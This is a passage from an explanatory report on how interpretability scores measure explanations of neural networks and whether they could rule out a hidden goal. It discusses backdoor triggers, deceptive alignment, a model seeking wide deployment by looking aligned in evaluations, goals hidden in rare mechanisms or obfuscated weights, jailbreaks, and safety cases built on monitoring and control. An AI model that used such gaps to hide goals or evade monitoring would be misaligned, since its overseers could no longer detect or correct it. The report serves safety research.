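The incentive changes when researchers compare the explanation with the network's own output instead of the true answers. A map that uses only A matches the network's answer on 99.9% of inputs, so its completeness score is (0.999 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.998. Adding T now raises the score to 1. To score the probabilities, researchers can replace the loss with KL divergence. Without T, the divergence is 0 on ordinary inputs and 4.50 nats on triggered ones, which averages to 0.0045 nats. Always predicting even odds gives an average divergence of 0.637 nats, so the score is 1 − 0.0045 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 0.993.

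| Score for a list containing only A | Target: true answers | Target: network's output | Network's output, triggered inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept completeness | 1.002 | 0.998 | −1 |
| Loss recovered, or the same formula with KL divergence | 1.007 | 0.993 | −6.1 |
| Share through named features | – | 0.9993 | 0.33 |

When the target is the network's output, leaving out the trigger does lower the score, but by less than one percentage point, and leaving out a rarer trigger would lower it even less. The omission is obvious only in the last column, which requires a set of triggered inputs.

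### Controls with random features

In the trigger example, the explanation is good but has one gap. Researchers have also tested whether the scores are low when the network contains little learned computation or when the features are partly random.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the learned weights. As a further control, they ran the trained models on random noise, so that a token no longer had a consistent starting activation.

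A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each dictionary. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from each label whether the feature was active on the marked tokens. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomized models. The gap in label scores was wider for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

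Loss recovered doesn't have this problem, but only because it can't be used on a randomized model. Such a model predicts badly whether it runs on its own activations, on reconstructions or on zeros, so the denominator of the score is close to zero.

The features did differ in that those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. If a random network passes on patterns from the text, or even amplifies them, as Heap and colleagues suggest, the dictionary might describe what that network does quite accurately. The labels would then be correct but would not describe anything a model learned in training.

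In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial data built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. The researchers gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

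The recovered features were almost all common ones, which explains part of the mismatch. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. But the mismatch also appeared in another test, where every feature was equally common. The same three designs explained about 67% of the variance and recovered almost nothing. One of them matched three features out of 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible, but a reader couldn't have told from the variance explained that the other three had failed.

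Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose training was restricted. Each dictionary had 73,728 features and was trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. In one restricted version, every feature's direction stayed at its random starting value. In a second, the directions could move only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 to their starting values. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed when each feature would be active.

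The second version came close to the ordinary dictionaries on every test:

| Test | Ordinary dictionary | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, researchers transfer feature strengths from one subject to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A good result is that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Because this tests cause and effect, the near-equal result is more surprising here than in the other tests. Korznikov and colleagues think that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance.

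"Near random" needs some qualification, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, and the encoder in this version was free to learn. The two stricter versions, with one part completely fixed, explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. So variance explained distinguishes trained features from fully random ones, but it gives little evidence that the trained features are right. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and recommend that new designs clearly outperform these controls.

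### Several explanations for one network

Even when an explanation beats random controls, other explanations may fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. In one network that had learned XOR, they found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. When the researchers instead searched the network for two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches. These counts grew with network size.

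One circuit can have several interpretations that each predict every activation correctly. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when both of its inputs are active. If "active" means "true" and "inactive" means "false", the neuron computes AND. If "active" means "false" and "inactive" means "true", it computes OR, because it is inactive whenever at least one input is inactive.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If rival explanations all predict the same behavior and the same effects of interventions, the choice between them may not matter in practice. Work from 2026 gives conflicting evidence on how often rival explanations agree in this way in language models.

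In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a token that followed the same sequence earlier in the text. They found some circuits using common tokens and others using rare ones. The circuits contained different connections, but this may not mean that the models handle rare tokens differently. Connections found only with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The method did detect a real difference in small transformers that the researchers had trained to switch between two rules.

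The same work shows that a circuit can also score too high when the evaluation keeps connections outside the circuit. A circuit consists of selected connections, but many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports less reassuring results. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would write compatible accounts. Mahale studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, such as the ablation method and the evaluation metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed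 rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behavior is mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it is in late ones. Requiring every analyst to use the same metric would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4%. Some of the disagreement arises because the circuits differ in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and considered only which layers they pointed to, the statements still differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. Agreement in how the circuits functioned was barely above chance, so they were not different ways of producing the same result.

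The two results may be compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method, sometimes measuring whether a circuit is enough for the task and sometimes whether the model needs it. The tasks also differ. Mahale studied only GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, for which the model is known to have backup heads.

The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in language models from three families. Alternative groups that produced the same answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. Zero ablation and resample ablation gave completely different results for which neurons mattered.

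A single circuit can also score high when the model uses different mechanisms for different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes a circuit that combined two distinct mechanisms and was about as faithful as separate circuits for each. A researcher who assumed that the model handled all the examples in the same way could not tell from the combined circuit's score that this was wrong.

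One response is to ask a question that doesn't require choosing among the rivals. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an interpretation without stating what it is. They alter parts of a model that don't affect the behavior, which gives variants that should have the same interpretation. Then they check whether the model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If q is the share of comparisons in which they do, the score is

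congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

If the two models are interchangeable, q is about one half and the score is about 1. If a model always resembles its own variant more, q is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four designs sorted the numbers, and two counted them. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. On the indirect-object task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. But it can't replace labels, because two models could be congruent without anyone knowing what either is doing.

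Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. A reconstruction score supports the claim that a dictionary is one sparse way to describe the activations, not that its features are the model's only true concepts. A good label score shows that the label predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature causes. Ablating a circuit shows what the ablation does on the tested prompts, but not that the behavior is located only in that circuit.

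Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. In the trigger network, the explanation with only A and the explanation with both A and T are indistinguishable on any set of inputs without the trigger. The difference between them matters because they make opposite predictions once T appears.

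### Five dimensions instead of one score

No single score covers all of these problems, so Barez and colleagues propose judging an explanation on five dimensions and reporting every result, including unfavorable ones.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
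| Completeness | How much of the behavior do the identified parts account for? | Loss recovered, behavioral coverage, unexplained variance |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior? | Performance with the parts disabled, or with only those parts working |
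| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's behavior |

*Behavioral coverage* is the newest of these measures to appear here. Let s(S, x) be the change in the model's performance on input x when researchers replace the activations of the identified parts S. Then

coverage = share of inputs for which |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest effect that they consider meaningful. Coverage counts inputs, so a huge effect on a few of them can't make up for having no effect on the rest, as it can in an average.

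Coverage still doesn't detect the missing trigger. Suppose S contains only the feature for A, performance is the probability of the right answer, and τ is 0.1. Replacing A with an uninformative value changes that probability from 0.99 to 0.5 on ordinary inputs and from 0.01 to 0.5 on triggered inputs. The size of the effect is 0.49 in both cases, which is above τ, so coverage is 100%. The network does use A on every input, but coverage doesn't show whether it also uses something else.

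The list also does well on other measures. Sufficiency is performance with only S working, divided by the full model's performance, which gives 0.99 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 1.001. A person who knows only about A can predict 99.9% of the network's answers, compared with 50% by guessing. The necessity score is lower, at 1 − 0.5 ÷ 0.989 ≈ 0.49, but only because the formula doesn't correct for chance. A feature scores about 0.5 even if the network can only guess without it.

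The rest of the protocol addresses several of the problems in this section. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing results with random directions, individual neurons and random sets of components of the same size. They also recommend repeating the analysis with different seeds and settings, and examining the inputs that the explanation covers poorly. They expect few explanations to do well everywhere. They say a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behavior.

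They also acknowledge that other formulas might suit some purposes better, that thresholds such as τ may have no theoretical basis, and that results can depend on the task. They add that running all five kinds of test is expensive, especially those that need human participants.

One measure in the framework would expose the missing trigger. Counterfactual effect recovery takes the activations of S from an input x₂ that shows the behavior of interest and puts them into the run on an input x₁ that doesn't. With M for performance, the score is

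[M(x₁ with S from x₂) − M(x₁)] ÷ [M(x₂) − M(x₁)]

If the two inputs have the same value of A and only x₂ contains the trigger, copying the feature for A changes nothing. The score is then (0.99 − 0.99) ÷ (0.01 − 0.99) = 0, which means the feature for A accounts for none of the reversal. But to run this test, researchers need an input on which the network reverses its answer, and they must treat the reversal as a behavior to be explained.

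## Whether any percentage could rule out an unrecognized goal

No score described so far could rule out an unrecognized goal, even at 100%. Most of the scores are averages over a sample of inputs, and a rarely active mechanism has almost no effect on an average. A goal could also work through features that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly. A high score can still be evidence against some goals, especially those that often influence a model's behavior, but researchers disagree about how useful this evidence is. Some methods are designed to give stronger guarantees, but so far they either apply only to very small models or guarantee little about rare inputs.

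### How an average hides a rare mechanism

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3.0 nats. The baseline raises it to 8.0, and splicing in a dictionary's reconstructions raises it to 3.1. The loss recovered is

1 − (3.1 − 3.0) ÷ (8.0 − 3.0) = 1 − 0.1 ÷ 5 = 98%

Now suppose the model has a mechanism that is active on one token in a million, and that leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 5 nats. This is a large change, since it makes the right token about e⁵ ≈ 148 times less likely. Over all tokens, however, it adds only 5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000005 nats to the average. A dictionary that missed this mechanism and reproduced everything else perfectly would score

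1 − 0.000005 ÷ 5 = 99.9999%

The dictionary that scores 98% falls short by 0.1 nats, a gap large enough to include the effects of 20,000 such mechanisms. If a service generated a billion tokens a day, a mechanism active on one token in a million would be active about 1,000 times a day.

Such a small effect would be hard to measure, because a real dictionary also makes many errors on other tokens. Suppose the rise in loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. On a test of 10 million tokens, the average rise has a standard error of about 0.00016 nats, which is about 30 times the effect of the missing mechanism. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 40 billion tokens.

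A test may also contain no inputs that activate the unrecognized goal. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. On text with no sign of that date, the mechanism that changes its behavior is never active, so omitting it from the labeled concepts doesn't lower the percentage explained. Hilton points out that failures too rare to find by random sampling can become much more common when the inputs change.

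The loss also measures only how well the model predicts text that somebody has already written, so it may not reflect a goal that mainly affects what the model does when it writes or acts by itself.

### Three places where a goal could be

The shopping assistant's steering toward one brand might be in the residual, in a feature with a misleading label, or in a combination of accurately labeled features.

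If the dictionary has no feature for the steering, the information behind it is in the residual. Splicing in the reconstructions removes that information, so the assistant steers less, and a test with enough of the relevant conversations would show a difference. Completeness scores are best suited to detecting this case.

Dictionaries do lose safety-relevant information in this way. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. A linear probe trained on the original activations was nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak not seen in training. A probe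 trained on the dictionary's reconstructions did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost information about intent.

Individual features did no better. A probe that used only one feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features it could, but it was less accurate than the ordinary probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the model has a concept of harmful intent that the dictionaries failed to learn, or has no single concept of it and the ordinary probe combined many others.

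In the second case, the dictionary has a feature for the steering, but the feature is labeled "brand names". The reconstruction includes the feature at the right strength, so the spliced model steers customers exactly as the original does, and loss recovered and variance explained can both be 100%. The label could also score well even though it doesn't mention the steering.

The third case needs no mislabeled feature. Let h be 1 when the customer is hesitant and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the favored brand is in stock and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a later layer adds

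3 × max(0, h + b − 1)

to the logit for recommending that brand. This is 0 unless both features are active. When they are, it is 3, which multiplies the odds of the recommendation by e³ ≈ 20. The dictionary can reconstruct both features perfectly, and the labels "hesitant customer" and "brand in stock" can both be accurate. The steering comes from the weights of the later layer, which the splice leaves unchanged.

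An attribution graph could show both features contributing to the recommendation. But the graph for a helpful recommendation might look much the same, since a good salesperson also considers what is in stock and whether the customer is unsure. Researchers would have to notice that, over many conversations, the pattern benefits the brand at the customer's expense.

There are also too many combinations of features to examine one by one. The roughly 12 million features in use in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs. Even 300 features active on a single token form 44,850 pairs, and a goal might depend on more than two features.

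A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, makes a similar argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing another goal. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, but examining neurons one at a time would miss the deception, because it "lives in how the components interact". A useful decomposition would need parts that are harmless individually and can't combine to produce a harmful result.

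The same difficulty came up when Goldowsky-Dill asked how developers would find the features of high concern in Grosse's safety-case sketch. Grosse's team agreed that there may be no single feature that is a reliable enough sign. They suggested rules for combinations of features, such as raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active but features for attributing the thought to a fictional character are not. Such a rule could reduce false alarms, but someone has to think of the combination first.

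A perfect reconstruction score therefore rules out an unrecognized goal in only the first of the three places, and only if the residual is zero on every input the model might receive. A measured score of 100% covers only the inputs in the test.

### Whether partial understanding is enough

One argument for taking the scores seriously is that a goal matters only if the model uses it. If a goal guides the model in many situations, something that represents it must influence the output in many of them. That dictionary had an even chance of including a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary of that size would therefore probably have a feature for a goal that is active on one token in 1,000, if the model represents the goal as a single direction.

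Even a goal that the network uses often might barely change loss recovered. If the goal changes the loss by 0.05 nats on one token in 1,000, leaving it out adds 0.00005 nats to the average loss and lowers the score in the earlier example by 0.001 percentage points. Frequent use makes a goal easier to find, but researchers would be more likely to find it by disabling features and observing what changes, or by noticing a feature that recurs in the attribution graphs of unrelated prompts, than from an average score.

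A model might constantly use a goal without visibly misbehaving. *Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the example of a model whose goal is to be deployed as widely as possible, and which would therefore try to look aligned in every evaluation. This goal would affect nearly everything the model did, which is a reason to look inside the model. But the goal might work through accurately labeled features for what users and evaluators want, and an honest assistant needs those features too.

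Researchers can also calculate scores on the inputs where a failure would matter most. Suppose they collect situations where a model could disable its own monitoring, and the rare mechanism from the first example is active on 1% of tokens there. If the other numbers stay the same, missing it adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 nats and lowers the score to 99%, a shortfall 10,000 times as large as on ordinary text. The harmful-intent experiment shows that such tests can reveal a loss that doesn't show up on general text, but researchers have to guess which situations to include.

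Useful safety work may also not need a complete account. Smith and colleagues write that "a decent approximation" might be enough to study deception or to detect a model that only pretends to be aligned. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of this work, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complex environments. The team now prefers tasks with measurable results, such as identifying a hidden goal that researchers have given a model, and tries the simplest method first.

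Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees" that some people want (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). He recommends a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, including simple probes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes tests, where simple steering of activations was more effective than more complex methods.

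Leo Gao, the first author of the 2024 work on GPT-4's dictionary, argues for the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares understanding a model's mechanism to using a debugger, which shows a program's internal state. Without one, a programmer has to guess from a few printed messages and may be misled. A researcher who studies only a model's behavior has a similar problem when trying to tell whether the model is scheming. Gao also expects a safety method to be more likely to keep working in future models if people know why it works.

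Gao does not think current scores show anything close to full understanding. The strictest tests include replacing activations with values predicted from labels, and causal scrubbing, which replaces them with activations from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Gao says the strongest metrics give existing techniques "a score of precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones to measure progress.

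The progress Gao describes comes from training new models whose weights are mostly zero. In these models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviors roughly as complex as the one performed by GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, where each attention head has 64 channels. The new circuits still work when everything else in the model is fixed at its average over all of the training text. But these models are not the ones in use, and randomly chosen neurons in them are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits. Gao hopes this work could lead to an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small 2018 model, and concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible.

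According to the first comment on Gao's post, answering even one question about a model with certainty can require an account of the whole network. To be sure that a model has no hidden goal, for example, researchers would have to show that no structure anywhere in the network invalidates their answer. Backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make this a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

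Another commenter thinks the pragmatic approach is also limited, because developers who train or select models using an interpretability signal may favor models that hide the relevant information from it. A fuller explanation might be harder to evade and would give developers a better chance of correcting the cause.

Gao and Nanda disagree about which research is most worthwhile, but neither suggests that a current completeness score could rule out a hidden goal. Their disagreement matters more for deciding how to use an imperfect explanation. An explanation that covers half of a computation can help researchers find a suspicious feature, but the missing half is the main problem if they want to show that no such feature exists.

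### What safety cases ask of interpretability

Grosse's interpretability sketch is part of Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's risk scale for models that might cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks or by copying themselves to other computers. The sketches are hypothetical and aren't company policy. For the interpretability sketch, developers would use sparse autoencoders or similar methods in three ways:

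- **Monitoring.** They would watch for features associated with deception, harmful plans and harmful intent.
- **Steering.** They would change the strength of features to test whether the model behaves differently when it believes that it is in real use.
- **Red-blue games.** One team would create misaligned models on purpose, and another would try to detect them with the interpretability tools.

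The sketch does set a threshold on the number of activations, and developers would withdraw the model if there were more than a "handful". But a dictionary that lacks the relevant feature can't record its activations, so the rule on its own is easier to satisfy with a worse dictionary. The red-blue games partly correct for this by testing whether the tools find known problems, although the planted problems may differ from those that arise naturally.

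The other two sketches depend less on understanding the model. One assumes the model may be malicious and uses trusted monitors and restricted access to limit what it can do. The other checks whether training rewards deception. *Three Sketches* acknowledges that none of the three fully deals with the risk of sabotage, and that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible.

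Anthropic has since written a longer argument that focuses on a real model, Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the risk of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". To argue that Opus 4 has no consistent dangerous goals, Anthropic (2025) relies on evidence such as an alignment audit, monitoring, and trials on models with planted misbehavior.

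*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes work that took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative paths to catastrophe. Developers had hoped to rely on three separate arguments: that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, that it is aligned, and that they could control it if it weren't. Bowman considers this approach inadequate for today's models, which can already do many dangerous things if nobody monitors them.

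Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions for each risk level, gave interpretability a prominent role in plans for ASL-4. They suggested that developers might have to show from a model's mechanisms that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically. That wording is no longer current, because Anthropic has replaced version 2.2 of the policy with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main parts of the new version include a roadmap and a risk report.

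None of these requirements sets a minimum for loss recovered, the replacement score or any other share of computation explained. This is reasonable because rare mechanisms have little effect on an average. A model could meet a 99% requirement on ordinary text while containing thousands of rare mechanisms that its dictionary missed.

### Guarantees beyond a measured average

Amodei hopes that interpretability will help people "set bounds on the range of possible errors" that a model can make. Such bounds must cover untested inputs as well as tested ones. Four kinds of measure partly provide them.

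| Measure | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a sparse autoencoder | The model's average loss is below a limit, with 95% confidence | New text from the same source as the test | 8 billion parameters |
| Compact proof | Accuracy is at least a certain value | All inputs of a small, fully specified task | A small transformer |
| Adversarial search | The explanation fails on the inputs found | Only the inputs found | Any model that researchers can run |
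| Surprise accounting | Nothing with certainty, but it measures how much remains unexplained | A specified range of inputs | 32 parameters, for a more or less full explanation |

#### Certificates for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, test whether a dictionary preserves enough information to put a limit on the original model's loss. First they collect the features that are active on one sample of text. Then they run the model through a reconstruction that uses only those features, on a separate sample. The limit is the sum of four terms:

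limit = loss through the features + average change in loss from reconstruction + penalty for features outside the collection + margin for sampling error

The losses are in bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also mix each prediction equally with a uniform guess over all tokens, so that no single token can have an unlimited loss. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences, the limit is

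6.207 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 = 7.919 bits

The third term comes from the 0.29% of test sequences that needed a feature outside the collection. Each could change the loss by at most 16.97 bits, so the term is 0.0029 × 16.97 ≈ 0.049 bits.

Testing the model directly gives a tighter limit of about 5.5 bits, so the longer route is useful only for testing the dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly. This is a very lenient standard, but the dictionaries for layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B couldn't meet it with any amount of test text. At layer 4, the spliced model's most likely token matched the original's less than 1% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30. The layer made much less difference for GPT-2 small.

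The certificate covers the average loss on new text from C4, the collection of web pages that supplied the test sequences, but not the loss on the worst input or on text from elsewhere. The rare mechanism from the first example would change the average by about 0.000007 bits, and the margin for sampling error is about 100,000 times larger. The certificate also doesn't cover labels, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear.

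#### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input without sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small transformer to find the largest of several numbers and proved a lower bound on its accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this work and compares proofs by their length and by how close the accuracy they guarantee is to the true accuracy.

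The longest proof consists of running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. The shortest establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. Proofs between these extremes use knowledge of how the network works to avoid checking every case. A good explanation therefore has a measurable benefit, because it allows a shorter proof of the same guaranteed accuracy, or a higher guaranteed accuracy from a proof of the same length.

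Checking every input quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, and one that takes eight has about 280 trillion. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

ARC doubts that shorter proofs can solve this problem for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might interact, even when the interactions are accidental and mostly cancel out. Each interaction adds a worst-case error, which lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee. For example, to prove that a neuron detects curves, researchers would have to show that no other neuron cancels its input. In practice, they assume that no such neuron exists unless they have found one.

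Even a proof that the model is at least 99% accurate on the 17 million inputs would allow it to be wrong on up to about 168,000 of them. Ruling out a particular bad answer would require a proof that the model never gives it.

#### Searching for inputs where an explanation fails

Researchers can search for inputs on which an explanation fails instead of trying to prove that it always works. An adversarial search looks for the input x that maximizes |M(x) − C(x)|, where M(x) is the model's result and C(x) is the proposed circuit's result. A large difference on even one input proves that the explanation is incomplete, whatever its average score, but finding no such input proves very little unless the search has covered every input.

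Knowledge of the circuit can guide the search. For example, repeating a second name in the indirect-object sentences made GPT-2 small fail much more often, as one would expect from its circuit. But some triggers are nearly impossible to find by trial and error. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens changed its behavior only after a password of five particular tokens, there would be 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible passwords. Partly correct passwords might have no effect on the model, so there would be no sign that a guess was close.

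Tests on random inputs are much weaker. A circuit passes the equivalence test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* if it does better than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass despite enormous errors on a few inputs. Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand met all of the paper's strict criteria, so the circuits from trained models did not fail simply because the criteria are impossible to meet.

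#### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC is looking for explanations that are less strict than proofs but don't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It judges an explanation by *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts how many details of the network had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work, which penalizes an explanation that just lists every case.

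ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs. It has two similar halves whose outputs feed into a final gate, and it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation uses | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
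| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so knowing that the final gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total surprise by itself. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

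This measure treats exceptions differently than an average does. Suppose the circuit output FALSE on one of the 256 inputs. An explanation that predicted TRUE everywhere would still be right 99.6% of the time, but its remaining surprise would be infinite because it gave the exception a probability of zero. If it instead gave FALSE a 1 in 256 chance on each input, the remaining surprise would be about 9.4 bits, a large addition to 23 bits. The exception counts only if somebody has found it or can deduce it from the circuit.

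Surprise accounting also gives ARC a definition of full understanding. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the model. In practice, ARC has achieved this only for tiny networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes models trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- **10 parameters.** The model handles two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation predicts this error rate from the weights and has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimization in training.
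- **32 parameters.** The model handles three numbers with an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC believes that it more or less understands this model, but is less sure.
- **432 parameters.** The model handles ten numbers with an accuracy of 95.3%. ARC worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. Most of the others have too many connections for the same approach.

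For the largest of these models, the researchers know enough to build a better one by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But with the same amount of computation, they can estimate the trained model's accuracy better by testing it on random lists than by using their explanation. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if the explanation gave an equally good estimate. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still describes models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

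These explanations cover lists of random numbers from a specified distribution, and they don't provide certainty. They rest on the assumption that a network has no further structure until somebody points it out, much as people estimate without proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. A new discovery about the network can therefore overturn the conclusion.

ARC plans to estimate from a large model's weights how often it would cause a catastrophe, without needing to observe one. It already has a method that estimates the average output of some simple networks more efficiently than testing them on random inputs. However, this advantage holds on average across networks with random weights, but training gives networks structure that the method would need to take into account. ARC also lacks a way to make such estimates for realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot.

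Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a goal were hidden in a model's weights this way, researchers couldn't find it by studying the finished model, even with all of its weights. ARC therefore wants to monitor training and record new structure as it forms.

ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can yet use the mechanism of GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, to predict how often it will solve simple math problems. The director estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

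## What audits of models with planted goals have shown

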